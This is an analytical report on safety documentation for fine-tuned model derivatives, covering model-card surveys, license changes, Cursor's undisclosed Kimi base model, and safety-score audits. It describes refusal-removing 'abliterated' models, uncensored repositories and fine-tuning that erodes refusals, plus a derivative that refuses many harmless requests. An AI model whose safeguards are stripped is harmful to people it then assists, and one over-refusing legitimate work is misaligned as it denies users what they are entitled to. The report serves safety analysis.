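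Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11% to 48%, while the comparison group showed no significant change. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, about the same as the comparison group's 2.4%. Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch, but it fell on November 24 that year, within three weeks of both batches, so it doesn't explain why only the second batch showed an effect. The experiment is weak evidence that a good card increases downloads, and it didn't measure whether anyone used the models more safely.

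By 2026, almost every popular model had a card. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 11, 2026:

| What they looked for | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| Safety-related terms in the card | 376 | 75.2% |
| A reference to an acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |
| An explicit license | 425 | 85.0% |

The 75.2% figure overstates how many developers disclose anything useful about safety. The researchers searched for keywords based on a list of risks from NIST, the US standards agency, and a keyword search can't distinguish a test result from a passing mention. A card that contained only the sentence "We have not evaluated this model's safety" could count toward the figure.

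The results for individual topics also look suspect. The search found terms related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers in the cards of 256 models, more than half of the sample. So many developers are unlikely to have tested whether their models could help with such weapons. The card for a model that reads chemistry papers might match simply because of its subject. Chae and colleagues complain that safety sections often rely on broad warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", without any account of how the developer tested the model or where it failed.

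Keyword counts can also miss disclosures. If a developer publishes its safety results in a separate report and only links to it from the card, a search of the card would find few safety terms.

Among the 500 models, popularity, measured by downloads, explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance-related keywords a card contained. The developer mattered more, as Meta and Google used many of these keywords and Alibaba used few in its cards for Qwen.

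This seems to conflict with the 2022 survey, in which cards averaged 521 words for the top 100 models and 191 words overall. But Chae and colleagues looked only at the 500 most downloaded of roughly two million models. Popular models could have much better cards than obscure ones even if the 10th and 400th most popular have similar ones. The surveys also measured different things, and a long card may contain few safety terms.

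### Risk sections copied from other cards

*RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) reports that most risk sections on Hugging Face repeat text from another card. The researchers used a July 2024 snapshot of the site, with 765,973 models and 461,181 cards. They searched for sections on subjects such as risks, limitations, bias, ethical considerations and misuse, and found at least one in 64,116 cards (14%). In 96% of those, the risk text exactly duplicated another card's.

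The researchers kept one card for each distinct text, which left 2,672 cards. This means they removed 61,444 cards, or 96% of the total, which matches their headline figure. Each text appeared on an average of 24 cards.

The 14% is much lower than the 75.2% in the 2026 survey partly because Rao and colleagues included obscure models. They also looked for whole sections about risk, while the later survey could count a single word anywhere in the card, so a developer who mentioned a risk under "Training" would not be counted in the 14%.

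Model cards can contain identical risk sections for reasons other than people pasting in somebody else's warnings. A developer may reasonably use the same section for every size of a model, and training software may insert the same text into every card it produces. Hugging Face's standard template also has a place for bias, risks and limitations, so some of the duplicates could be placeholders that nobody filled in. The count of duplicates doesn't show how common each cause is.

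Repeating a warning can also be right, because a fine-tune may well have a prejudice that its base model learned from training data. Liang and colleagues quote a card whose author warned that the model "may have the same biases embedded within the original BERT model" (BERT is a widely used language model from Google). That sentence is useful because readers can trace the concern to BERT and look it up. Copying the base model's test results without attribution would be worse, because readers would assume that someone had run those tests on the derivative.

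Rao and colleagues propose a remedy, a tool called RiskRAG, that also reuses existing text. Given a description of a model, it searches the 2,672 cards and 649 reported AI incidents for similar models. The language model GPT-4o then rewrites the risks that RiskRAG finds and links them to possible uses. When 50 developers had to assess a model for use in hiring, 74% preferred RiskRAG's report to an ordinary card.

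A risk that RiskRAG lists for a model may have occurred only in another model. For example, the tool matched an incident involving Meta's LLaMA with other text generators, including Microsoft's phi-2. The match could be a reason for Microsoft to test phi-2, but it is not evidence on its own that phi-2 has the problem. If developers published RiskRAG's draft risk sections without checking them, more model cards would have risk sections based on other models. The researchers intend the tool as an aid for developers rather than a definitive solution.

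### What changes from parent to child

In the model families that Laufer and colleagues studied, cards become shorter from one generation to the next. When a parent and its child both had cards, the parent's was about twice as long on average, a difference of some 5,000 characters. About 30% of derivatives had a card with the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". The wording appeared in cards for fine-tunes and adapters but not for merges or compressed copies, which suggests it comes from the software people use for fine-tuning.

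The average covers pairs of models, so a base model with 1,000 derivatives counts 1,000 times. Large companies make many of the most popular base models and have the resources to write long cards. The 2:1 ratio therefore compares a typical derivative's card with its parent's, and probably exaggerates the difference between base models and derivatives in general.

A card's length also doesn't show which information was removed. Suppose one fine-tuner replaces several pages of benchmark tables with a link to the base model's card, while another keeps the tables and deletes the limitations. Both cards may be half as long as the original, but only the second has lost its main safety content.

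Some deletions make a card more accurate. Base models often support many languages, while derivatives tend to list one or a few, most often English. If someone fine-tunes a multilingual model only on English conversations and tests it only in English, listing only English is more honest than copying the full list. In 23% of the pairs with task information, the parent and child had different tasks, such as generating text and classifying it. The parent's statement of intended use would be misleading for many of those children.

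License changes are harder to defend. Among 320,065 parent-child pairs with license information, the license differed in 14.98%, or about 48,000 pairs. Laufer and colleagues found an order for the 20 most common licenses in which 84% of the changes went from an earlier license to a later one. Restrictive company licenses were mostly near the start of that order, and permissive licenses were mostly near the end.

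The license for Google's earlier Gemma models prohibited uses such as sexual chatbots and required anyone who passed on Gemma or a derivative to include a copy of the agreement. When a model derived from one of these had a different license, it was most often the permissive Apache 2.0 or MIT.

Replacing a model's license affects disclosure as well as copyright. In the 2026 survey, 17.8% of popular models had custom licenses with an acceptable use policy. When a derivative's developer replaces such a license with Apache 2.0, users lose the notice of forbidden uses, whether or not that notice was legally enforceable.

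Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure to be open outweighs the fear of legal enforcement. Carelessness could produce the same pattern. Permissive licenses make up over 60% of those reported on the site, so an uploader who picks a familiar license without thinking will often choose Apache 2.0 or MIT. The data come from license tags that uploaders entered, and some may be mistakes. In other cases, the base model's owner might have permitted the change.

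A derivative's maker can pass on the original terms. DeepSeek, for example, built some smaller models on other developers' models and trained them to imitate its own larger one. Chae and colleagues report that the smaller models are subject to both the MIT license and the terms of their base models. A user still has to find and read both sets of terms, but knows they exist.

### How many derivatives document safety

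Han and Takahashi came closer than the keyword surveys to counting safety disclosures in derivatives. They wanted to test how fine-tuning affects safety and needed reasonably well-documented models. In January 2026, they collected 2,688 fine-tunes and adapters made from four small models: Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-3-1B and DeepSeek-R1-1.5B.

They then narrowed the collection in two steps. A keyword filter for language about fine-tuning and safety, with terms such as "lora" (a common method of making adapters), "alignment" and "refusal", left 1,298 cards. A language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then answered four yes-or-no questions about each card.

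| Does the card document... | Cards with a "yes" | Share of all 2,688 derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| the task the maker trained the model for? | 1,067 | 39.7% |
| the training method? | 1,060 | 39.4% |
| the training dataset? | 362 | 13.5% |
| safety-related aims or measures? | 147 | 5.5% |

Only 65 cards (2.4%) got four yeses. Safety documentation was somewhat more common among derivatives of a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, where 324 of 3,353 (9.7%) had it.

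The 5.5% figure is uncertain. The filter rejected 1,390 cards before they reached the judge, and some of them may have discussed safety in words the filter didn't catch. Among the cards that did reach the judge, the share is 11.3%. The judge is a small language model and could have misclassified cards in either direction, but it would have had to miss a great many safety notes for the true share to approach a quarter.

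But a "yes" doesn't mean that the maker tried to make the model safe. From these collections, and a similar one for Qwen3.5-27B, Han and Takahashi chose 19 derivatives that publishers had posted under their own names, and recorded whether each card had a safety note. Eleven cards had one, but five of those belong to models whose makers removed refusals, reduced them or trained the model to bypass them. For one such model, the recorded note is "Removes default refusals". The cards of two models trained on a dataset called "sft-harm-data" had no safety note.

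The researchers deliberately chose a varied group, so five in eleven is not an estimate for Hugging Face as a whole. But it shows that counting safety notes would be a poor way to separate reassuring cards from alarming ones. A note about removed refusals is still a valuable disclosure, and more honest than keeping the base model's safety section. A company looking for a customer service chatbot can see at once that it should choose a different model.

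### A base model's card beside its derivatives' cards

The next table compares entries that Han and Takahashi took from the card of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with those for three derivatives in the same family. "Abliterated" is a common label for models that have been modified to remove refusals.

| Entry | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct (Meta) | Vikhr-Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | CyberXP_Agent_Llama_3.2_1B | Abliterated-Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
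|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Following instructions, with safety training | Following instructions with step-by-step reasoning | Assessing cyber threats | Removing refusals |
| Method | Reference model for the others | Further training on example answers | Further training on example answers | Direct editing of the weights |
| Training dataset | None listed | GrandMaster-PRO-MAX | Cybersecurity-Dataset-v1 | None listed |
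| Safety note | Meta's default safety measures | None | Human oversight | Refusals removed |

The first three lines of the Vikhr card contain new information. Its makers describe a narrower purpose than Meta's, explain how they trained the model and name the dataset they used. Their card is more open about training data than Meta's, although it covers only the training they added.

The disclosure disappears at the fourth line. Anyone who wants to know about the Vikhr model's safety has to find Meta's card, which describes the model before Vikhr's makers changed it. Vikhr's makers may have assumed that readers would follow the link to the base model. If so, a sentence saying that they had not repeated Meta's safety tests would have helped, because readers could otherwise assume that those results still apply.

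CyberXP's makers took a better approach by writing a safety note specific to their model's use. Meta could hardly have anticipated that someone would turn its small general-purpose model into a tool for assessing cyber threats. A wrong answer from such a tool might lead a company to ignore an attack, and the note's call for human oversight addresses that danger more directly than a copy of Meta's safety section would. The note would be more informative if it included the model's error rate.

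### Derivatives that do not name their base model

Any study based on metadata misses derivatives whose makers left the base-model field empty. Laufer and colleagues found that models with no recorded relatives were far more likely to have no card. Some of these models may have no relatives, but others are probably unlabeled derivatives. If so, the surveys of declared derivatives overstate how well derivatives are documented.

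Even a correctly completed field can leave out an important influence on a model. Developers often train a model on text that another model wrote, or use another model's judgments to decide which answers to reward. Chae and colleagues call this hidden heritage and note that developers rarely disclose it in a standard way. Users may be unable to tell whether a model's style of refusing requests came from its base model or from another company's system.

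Qwen3-1.7B-Sushi-Coder, one of the derivatives that Han and Takahashi tested, is a programming model based on Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B. One of its two training datasets is called "claude-4.5-opus-hr-250x", which suggests that it contains answers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The base-model field would lead a reader to Alibaba but not to Anthropic. A careful reader could guess the connection to Claude because the maker named the dataset, but no dataset documentation was found in most of the 2,688 cards counted. The safety card that Chae and colleagues propose would ask developers to list such influences along with the base model.

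Commercial products can have undisclosed base models too. On March 19, 2026, the American company Cursor released Composer 2, a closed model for programming, without naming its base model. Techzine's *Cursor's advanced AI coding model has Chinese origins* at first described Composer 2 as Cursor's "proprietary AI model". Three days later, Techzine added a correction, reporting that Cursor had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

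Accounts of the discovery differ. Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy* credits a developer called Fynn, who inspected responses from Cursor's service within hours of the release and found a model identifier that began "kimi-k2p5-rl". The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that the connection to Kimi came out after Kimi employees examined the model. Cursor soon confirmed the connection. Aman Sanger, a Cursor co-founder, said it had been "a miss to not mention the Kimi base" in the announcement and promised to do better with the next model.

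Cursor apparently had permission to use Kimi K2.5. Moonshot congratulated Cursor and described an authorized commercial arrangement through Fireworks AI, which hosts models. That permission did not help customers who had not known which model they were using.

Cursor defended itself by saying Composer 2 had become a very different model. Lee Robinson, a vice president at the company, said only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model had gone into the base, and Cursor's own training accounted for the rest. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), also from March, names Kimi K2.5 and describes that training. Cursor first trained the model on a large dataset of mostly code, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, on realistic programming tasks.

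This is a good reason not to call Composer 2 a renamed copy, and Techzine's correction went too far in describing it as "essentially nothing more than Kimi 2.5". But it doesn't justify leaving out the base model, because a training stage's share of computing power doesn't measure how much of the model's behavior came from that stage. Cursor's training concentrated on programming, so much of what Composer 2 can do in other subjects probably comes from Kimi K2.5.

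Because Composer 2 was extensively retrained, assessing its risks requires disclosures about both it and its base model. The base model's documentation may describe weaknesses to look for, but only tests of Composer 2 can show whether they remain. Customers who traced the model to Moonshot might still have learned little about its safety, since SemiAnalysis had found very few published safety results from Moonshot and the other Chinese developers it reviewed.

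Cursor reports that it chose a base model by testing candidates internally on coding knowledge, familiarity with Cursor's own code and ability to keep track of a program's state, and by considering how efficiently each would run. This tells customers why Kimi K2.5 suited Cursor. A company deciding whether to let the model work on confidential code would have other questions, such as how easily malicious instructions hidden in a file could mislead it.

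Cursor seems to have kept Sanger's promise. When it released Composer 2.5 on May 18, The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* named Kimi K2.5 as the starting point, citing Cursor. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reported that the new model used the same base as Composer 2. Cursor said 85% of the computing budget had gone into its own additional training.

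Outsiders who suspect that an open-weight model is a derivative can compare its weights with those of likely base models. They can't do this with a closed model like Composer 2. If Cursor had given it an internal name without "kimi" in it, customers might not have learned that it was based on a Kimi model until the company told them.

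## When an inherited safety statement is no longer true

A customer who knows a derivative's base model can look up the base model's safety results, but those results may not hold for the derivative. Suppose a base model refused 95% of harmful requests in its developer's tests, and somebody fine-tunes it to write recipes. The recipe model's maker can accurately report that result for the base model, but "this model refuses 95% of harmful requests" would be a claim about the recipe model, which nobody has tested. Many makers would like to make the weaker claim that the new model probably refuses about as often as the old one. Whether that claim is justified depends on how well refusals persist after fine-tuning.

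### The case for retesting and the main objection

The argument that makers must retest goes like this:

1. A safety test measures the behavior of one particular set of weights.
2. Fine-tuning changes the weights.
3. A change that leaves most behavior alone can still affect refusals.
4. Therefore a maker needs a new test before claiming the base model's result.

Few people would dispute the first two premises, so the argument depends on the third. The natural objection is that small changes usually have small effects. A model fine-tuned on recipes can still speak French and add numbers, so we might expect it to keep refusing to help with fraud. OpenAI reasoned similarly when it applied results from a near-final checkpoint of o1 to the version it released. If every change invalidated the old evidence, developers could never finish testing anything.

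Fine-tuning may weaken a model's refusals more easily than its French. Han and Takahashi cite research suggesting that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer, which would make it easy to disrupt. Fine-tuning data also tends to consist of requests followed by helpful answers. A model that sees 20,000 examples of compliance and no refusals might learn to comply more often, even if every request is harmless.

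### An audit of public derivatives

Han and Takahashi tested the derivatives they had selected from Hugging Face on 15 public benchmarks with 12,538 prompts. Five benchmarks measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, five whether it helps with cyberattacks, three whether it refuses harmless requests, and two its knowledge and reasoning. Three language models labeled each answer by majority vote. The researchers used about 60% of the prompts to develop a safety patch and based their scores on the rest.

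The safety score is 100 minus the percentage of harmful requests that succeed, averaged over the five benchmarks. Meta's Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored 55.8, and the eight models that Han and Takahashi compared with it averaged 50.9. Qwen3-1.7B scored 64.0, and its four derivatives averaged slightly higher, at 64.7.

The Llama figure should exclude one of the eight models, Llama-3.2-1B, because it is the earlier model that Meta trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests to create Instruct. It scored 17.5 points lower than Instruct, which reflects what Meta's training added rather than what later fine-tuning removed. Without that model, the average loss is about 3.1 points. Even if we treat the other seven as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of about 2.5 points to a loss of about 8.7.

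The averages also hide large differences between models. The table lists all eleven derivatives from the two families. The last column shows how far the weights in one middle layer had moved from those of the reference model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct or Qwen3-1.7B.

| Derivative | Safety note on its card | Change in safety score | Change in acceptance of harmless requests | Change in weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
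| Llama: Aegis-SFT-DPO | Content safety | −14.2 | −0.8 | 18.3% |
| Llama: Instruct-v2-FC | None | −5.7 | −1.7 | 1.3% |
| Llama: code-instruct | None | −3.1 | +12.6 | 18.3% |
| Llama: CyberXP_Agent | Human oversight | −2.0 | +10.3 | 3.8% |
| Llama: Abliterated | Refusals removed | −1.9 | −2.0 | 3.4% |
| Llama: APIGen-FC | Documented safety | −1.1 | −0.9 | 0.9% |
| Llama: Vikhr-Instruct | None | +6.2 | −0.5 | 2.4% |
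| Qwen: Sushi-Coder | None | −13.5 | −9.0 | 1.9% |
| Qwen: hh_harmful | None | −2.7 | −18.6 | 0.2% |
| Qwen: DynaGuard | Safety datasets named | +0.5 | −23.0 | 1.3% |
| Qwen: Qwen3-1.7B-FC | Refusal penalties | +18.5 | −29.7 | 0.1% |

Aegis scored 14.2 points below Instruct, while Vikhr scored 6.2 points above it. Vikhr accepted harmless requests about as often as Instruct did, so its higher score did not come from refusing everything. A cautious buyer who had only the cards would probably still choose Aegis over Vikhr, because Aegis's card describes training on a content-safety dataset.

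The Aegis result may be due to the model it was built from rather than its content-safety training. Aegis's weights differ from Instruct's by 18.3%, exactly as much as those of the earlier Llama-3.2-1B. This suggests that its maker started from the earlier model, which never had Meta's full safety training. If so, the content-safety training may have helped a little, because Aegis scored 3.3 points higher than that model. Code-instruct has the same 18.3% difference, so it may also have been built from the earlier model. The five derivatives that more clearly descend from Instruct lost only 0.9 points on average.

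A buyer who assumed that Aegis was as safe as Meta's Instruct would have been wrong, whether its maker weakened Meta's safety training or the model never had it. But the example is weaker evidence that fine-tuning damages safety than it first appears.

The weights of Sushi-Coder, the programming model, moved by only 1.9% in the measured layer, but its score fell by 13.5 points. Vikhr's weights moved slightly more, and its score rose. The weights of Qwen3-1.7B-FC, which its maker trained to use software tools, hardly moved, and its score rose by 18.5 points. A maker therefore can't predict from the size of a weight change how much safety will change, or even in which direction.

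Qwen3-1.7B-FC refused more harmful requests than the original Qwen model, but it also refused far more harmless ones. Refusal rates for harmless requests rose in all four Qwen derivatives, by 20.1 points on average. A maker who copied only Qwen's refusal rate for harmful requests would understate how well Qwen3-1.7B-FC refuses them and fail to warn users that it also refuses many legitimate requests.

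Safety notes were no better as a guide. Among the Llama derivatives, those with a note lost more on average than those without one. Among the Qwen derivatives, those with a note gained and those without one lost.

These scores may not generalize, because the derivatives aren't a random sample and those in the table are very small. Han and Takahashi tested four derivatives each of two larger models. On average, safety scores rose by 1.4 points for the Llama-3.1-8B derivatives and fell by 2.3 for the Qwen3.5-27B derivatives.

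Every model also received the same system prompt, with an instruction to refuse unsafe requests. That makes the comparison fair, but a company using a different prompt could get different results. The prompt may also help explain why Abliterated, whose maker set out to remove refusals, lost only 1.9 points. If it doesn't, either the removal largely failed or the benchmarks detect it poorly.

The labels are also noisy. In a check of about 276,000 answers from patched versions of the models, all three judges agreed on only 22.4%. Differences of one or two points in the table therefore mean very little, though differences of 13 or 18 points are harder to dismiss.

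### Fine-tuning on harmless data

A more controlled experiment supports the objection better. In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four instruction-following models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary conversations. They made 264 versions, discarded 29 that crashed or could no longer hold a sensible conversation, and sent each of the rest 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories. A safety classifier labeled the answers.

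The safety score (the percentage of safe answers) fell by an average of 2.58 points, which means eight or nine more unsafe answers out of 330. This change was not statistically significant. Of the four base models, only Google's Gemma became significantly less safe on average.

The fine-tuning methods LoRA and IA³, which add a small number of trainable values inside the model, usually preserved or improved safety. Two other methods, which learn an artificial prompt and place it before the user's text, more often reduced safety. The researchers also collected the settings of 49,982 adapters from Hugging Face and found that 48,007 used LoRA. The most common adapter method is therefore one of the safer ones, at least when the training data is harmless.

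However, the overall safety score can stay steady while safety declines in one category. Taraghi and colleagues found significant declines in safety for child abuse content, fraud, adult content and privacy violations, while the models became safer on malware. But with only 30 requests per category, a single answer changes a model's category score by 3.3 points, so a maker would need a larger test to confirm a problem in any one model.

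The two studies suggest that ordinary fine-tuning often has little effect on safety but occasionally has a large one. A maker who used LoRA on harmless data can reasonably say that models made this way tend to stay close to their base. But the maker shouldn't report the base model's refusal rate as the derivative's, because only a test can show whether this model is an exception.

Some developers of modified models deliberately make the inherited safety statement false by removing safeguards. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 12,360 Hugging Face repositories associated with the removal of safeguards, of which 8,164 were compressed copies.

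### Who has a legal duty to document a change

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model. According to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*, anyone who modifies one may become a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than one-third of the computing power used to train the original. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* says that the Commission's guidelines are not binding but will guide enforcement.

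We can check whether a typical fine-tune comes close to the one-third mark. A common estimate of the operations needed for training is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. In their longer runs, Taraghi and colleagues went through about 20,800 examples five times. If the model has 8 billion parameters and each example has 1,000 tokens, which is a generous assumption, the total is:

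6 × (8 × 10^9) × (20,800 × 1,000 × 5) ≈ 5 × 10^18 operations

The European Commission considers a model general-purpose if its developer used more than 10^23 operations to train it and it can generate language or certain other media. The one-third threshold for modifying such a model is therefore at least about 3.3 × 10^22 operations. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that a modifier can also use this figure when the computing power used to train the original model is unknown. The fine-tune in the example would need more than 6,000 times as much computing power to reach it.

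Cursor's Composer 2 is the kind of exception the rule would cover. By Cursor's figures, its own training used about three times the computing power that went into the base model, Kimi K2.5, or nine times the threshold. If Cursor offers the model in the EU, it probably counts as a provider there. But Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that a modifier's duties cover only the modification, so Cursor wouldn't have to document Kimi K2.5.

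Even a modifier above the threshold may have fewer documentation duties if it publishes the model openly. Chae and colleagues explain that the Act's documentation duties generally don't apply to models under a free and open-source license if the developer also publishes information about the architecture and usage. This exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

California's SB 53 also covers substantially modified models, but only above its threshold of 10^26 operations. Chae and colleagues write that only a few known models, all closed, have been documented or projected to exceed it. Someone who fine-tunes Llama-3.2-1B therefore does not have to file a report, however large the modification. The law will be harder to apply if a company publishes the weights of a model above the threshold and a small business fine-tunes it, because people could disagree about whether the business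 had developed a frontier model.

For most fine-tunes, then, safety documentation is voluntary. Compute thresholds reasonably spare a student who trains an adapter over a weekend from the paperwork of a large company, and a modifier can estimate computing power in advance. But a customer can't learn how a change affected the model from the amount of computing power used. Sushi-Coder's maker could stay far below any of these thresholds and still publish a model with a much lower safety score than its base.

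A narrower duty would fit the problem better. People could publish a derivative without testing it, as long as they didn't present another model's test results as the derivative's own. General laws against misleading customers may already forbid a company from misrepresenting results this way when it sells a product, but they would be harder to apply to a hobbyist who gives a model away.

### A safety card with a notice for derivatives

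The safety card that Chae and colleagues propose asks for the exact base model and checkpoint, the model's other influences, the safety training applied, and the model's observed behavior under misuse. Under a notice in the card, its safety statements apply only to "this specific release," and anyone who makes a derivative must update or replace the card with new evaluations. They may refer to the base model's card but not copy it word for word, and they should indicate which parts are still valid.

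The original developer can add this notice to every card with almost no effort. Makers of derivatives would do most of the work, since they would have to run tests and fill in a form with dozens of boxes. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that disclosures can overload people, but argue that developers who reuse models can understand disclosures better than ordinary consumers can. That is true of many companies, but less obviously true of hobbyists.

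The notice would mainly help honest makers who hadn't realized the old results might no longer apply. The entry for the exact base model would also have cleared up the uncertainty about Aegis. But a maker can ignore the notice, or check the box for "regression testing" after trying five prompts. The researchers accept that developers have reasons to report selectively, and suggest outside audits and checks by hosting sites.

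Chae and colleagues make numerical safety benchmarks optional in their form because they consider a model's origins more important. That choice seems misguided for this purpose. Readers can learn from a model's origins what to worry about, but they can only detect a loss like Sushi-Coder's by comparing the derivative's scores with those of its base.

### Lineage records and checks by hosting sites

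Chae and colleagues also suggest signed model cards and lineage records that software can read. A digital signature shows who issued a card and whether anyone has altered it since. If the card also includes a digital fingerprint of the weights it describes, a hosting site can compare that fingerprint with the file being offered. The site could show a warning when the safety results on a page belong to a different file.

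The hosting site and the makers of training software would pay to build such a system, and individual uploaders would have little to do. It would catch test results copied from a base model, even by accident, but not a false result that the original developer had signed. It would also put a warning on every compressed copy, because compression changes the file. Those warnings would be correct, since nobody had tested the copies, but people may stop reading a warning that appears on thousands of pages.

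A record doesn't help when a maker conceals the base model or names the wrong one. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* that sites hosting open-weight models often have no reliable way to verify what a maker says about the base model. But the weights can provide evidence. In *Witness Overlap*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) developed a way to tell which of two related models is the parent by comparing both with a third member of the family.

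Their method works because separate fine-tunes usually move a parent's weights in unrelated directions. Two children therefore lie in different directions when measured from their parent, while the parent and one child lie in more similar directions when measured from the other child. The researchers tested 176 language models from 16 families and identified the parent correctly in 95.3% of cases. The evaluation took about eight hours on one graphics processor, or less than three minutes per model.

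A large site could do this, at least for popular models. But the method needs a set of models already known to be related, and Li and colleagues treated uploaders' declarations as the correct answers, though some may be wrong. At an accuracy of 95.3%, a site that checked 100,000 pairs would misjudge about 4,700 of them. The result is therefore a better reason to question an uploader than to change a card automatically. Even a perfect family tree would not show whether a model still refuses harmful requests.

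### Retesting the derivative

Of these remedies, only retesting directly measures the change in safety, and a basic test costs little to run. Suppose a maker sends the same 300 harmful requests to the base model and the derivative. If the base refuses 285 (95%) and the derivative refuses 255 (85%), chance is very unlikely to explain the drop. If the derivative refuses 279 (93%), the difference could easily be chance. A test of this size would probably detect a loss as large as Sushi-Coder's but miss a small one.

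Chae and colleagues set the minimum at a spot check of key scenarios, which may be too little. With 20 requests, the same fall from 95% to 85% would mean 17 refusals instead of 19, a difference too small to support a conclusion.

The maker needs to test the base model as well, even if its card already gives a refusal rate. The original developer probably used different requests, settings and grading, so comparing that rate with the maker's own could show a loss where none occurred or hide a real one. The test should also include harmless requests, because otherwise a model like Qwen3-1.7B-FC would appear to have improved.

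A repaired derivative still needs testing. Han and Takahashi's patch raised the average safety score of their Llama group by 8.5 points, to slightly above Instruct's, but it lowered Vikhr's average across all four kinds of test by 1.8 points. A patch is another change to the weights, and the researchers recommend measuring its effects before releasing a model for any sensitive use.

It is less clear who should pay to test a derivative model. The derivative's maker knows most about what changed but may earn nothing from the model. A company that builds a product on the derivative has more money and more to lose, and it can test the model with its own system prompt and filters. But if 50 companies use the same derivative, they may all pay for the same basic test, and none has to publish the result.

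A hosting site could avoid this duplication by running one standard test on its most downloaded derivatives and their base models, then displaying both scores. The site would have to keep some of the test requests private and replace them from time to time. A low score could attract people looking for a model without safeguards, but many makers of such models already advertise that in the name.
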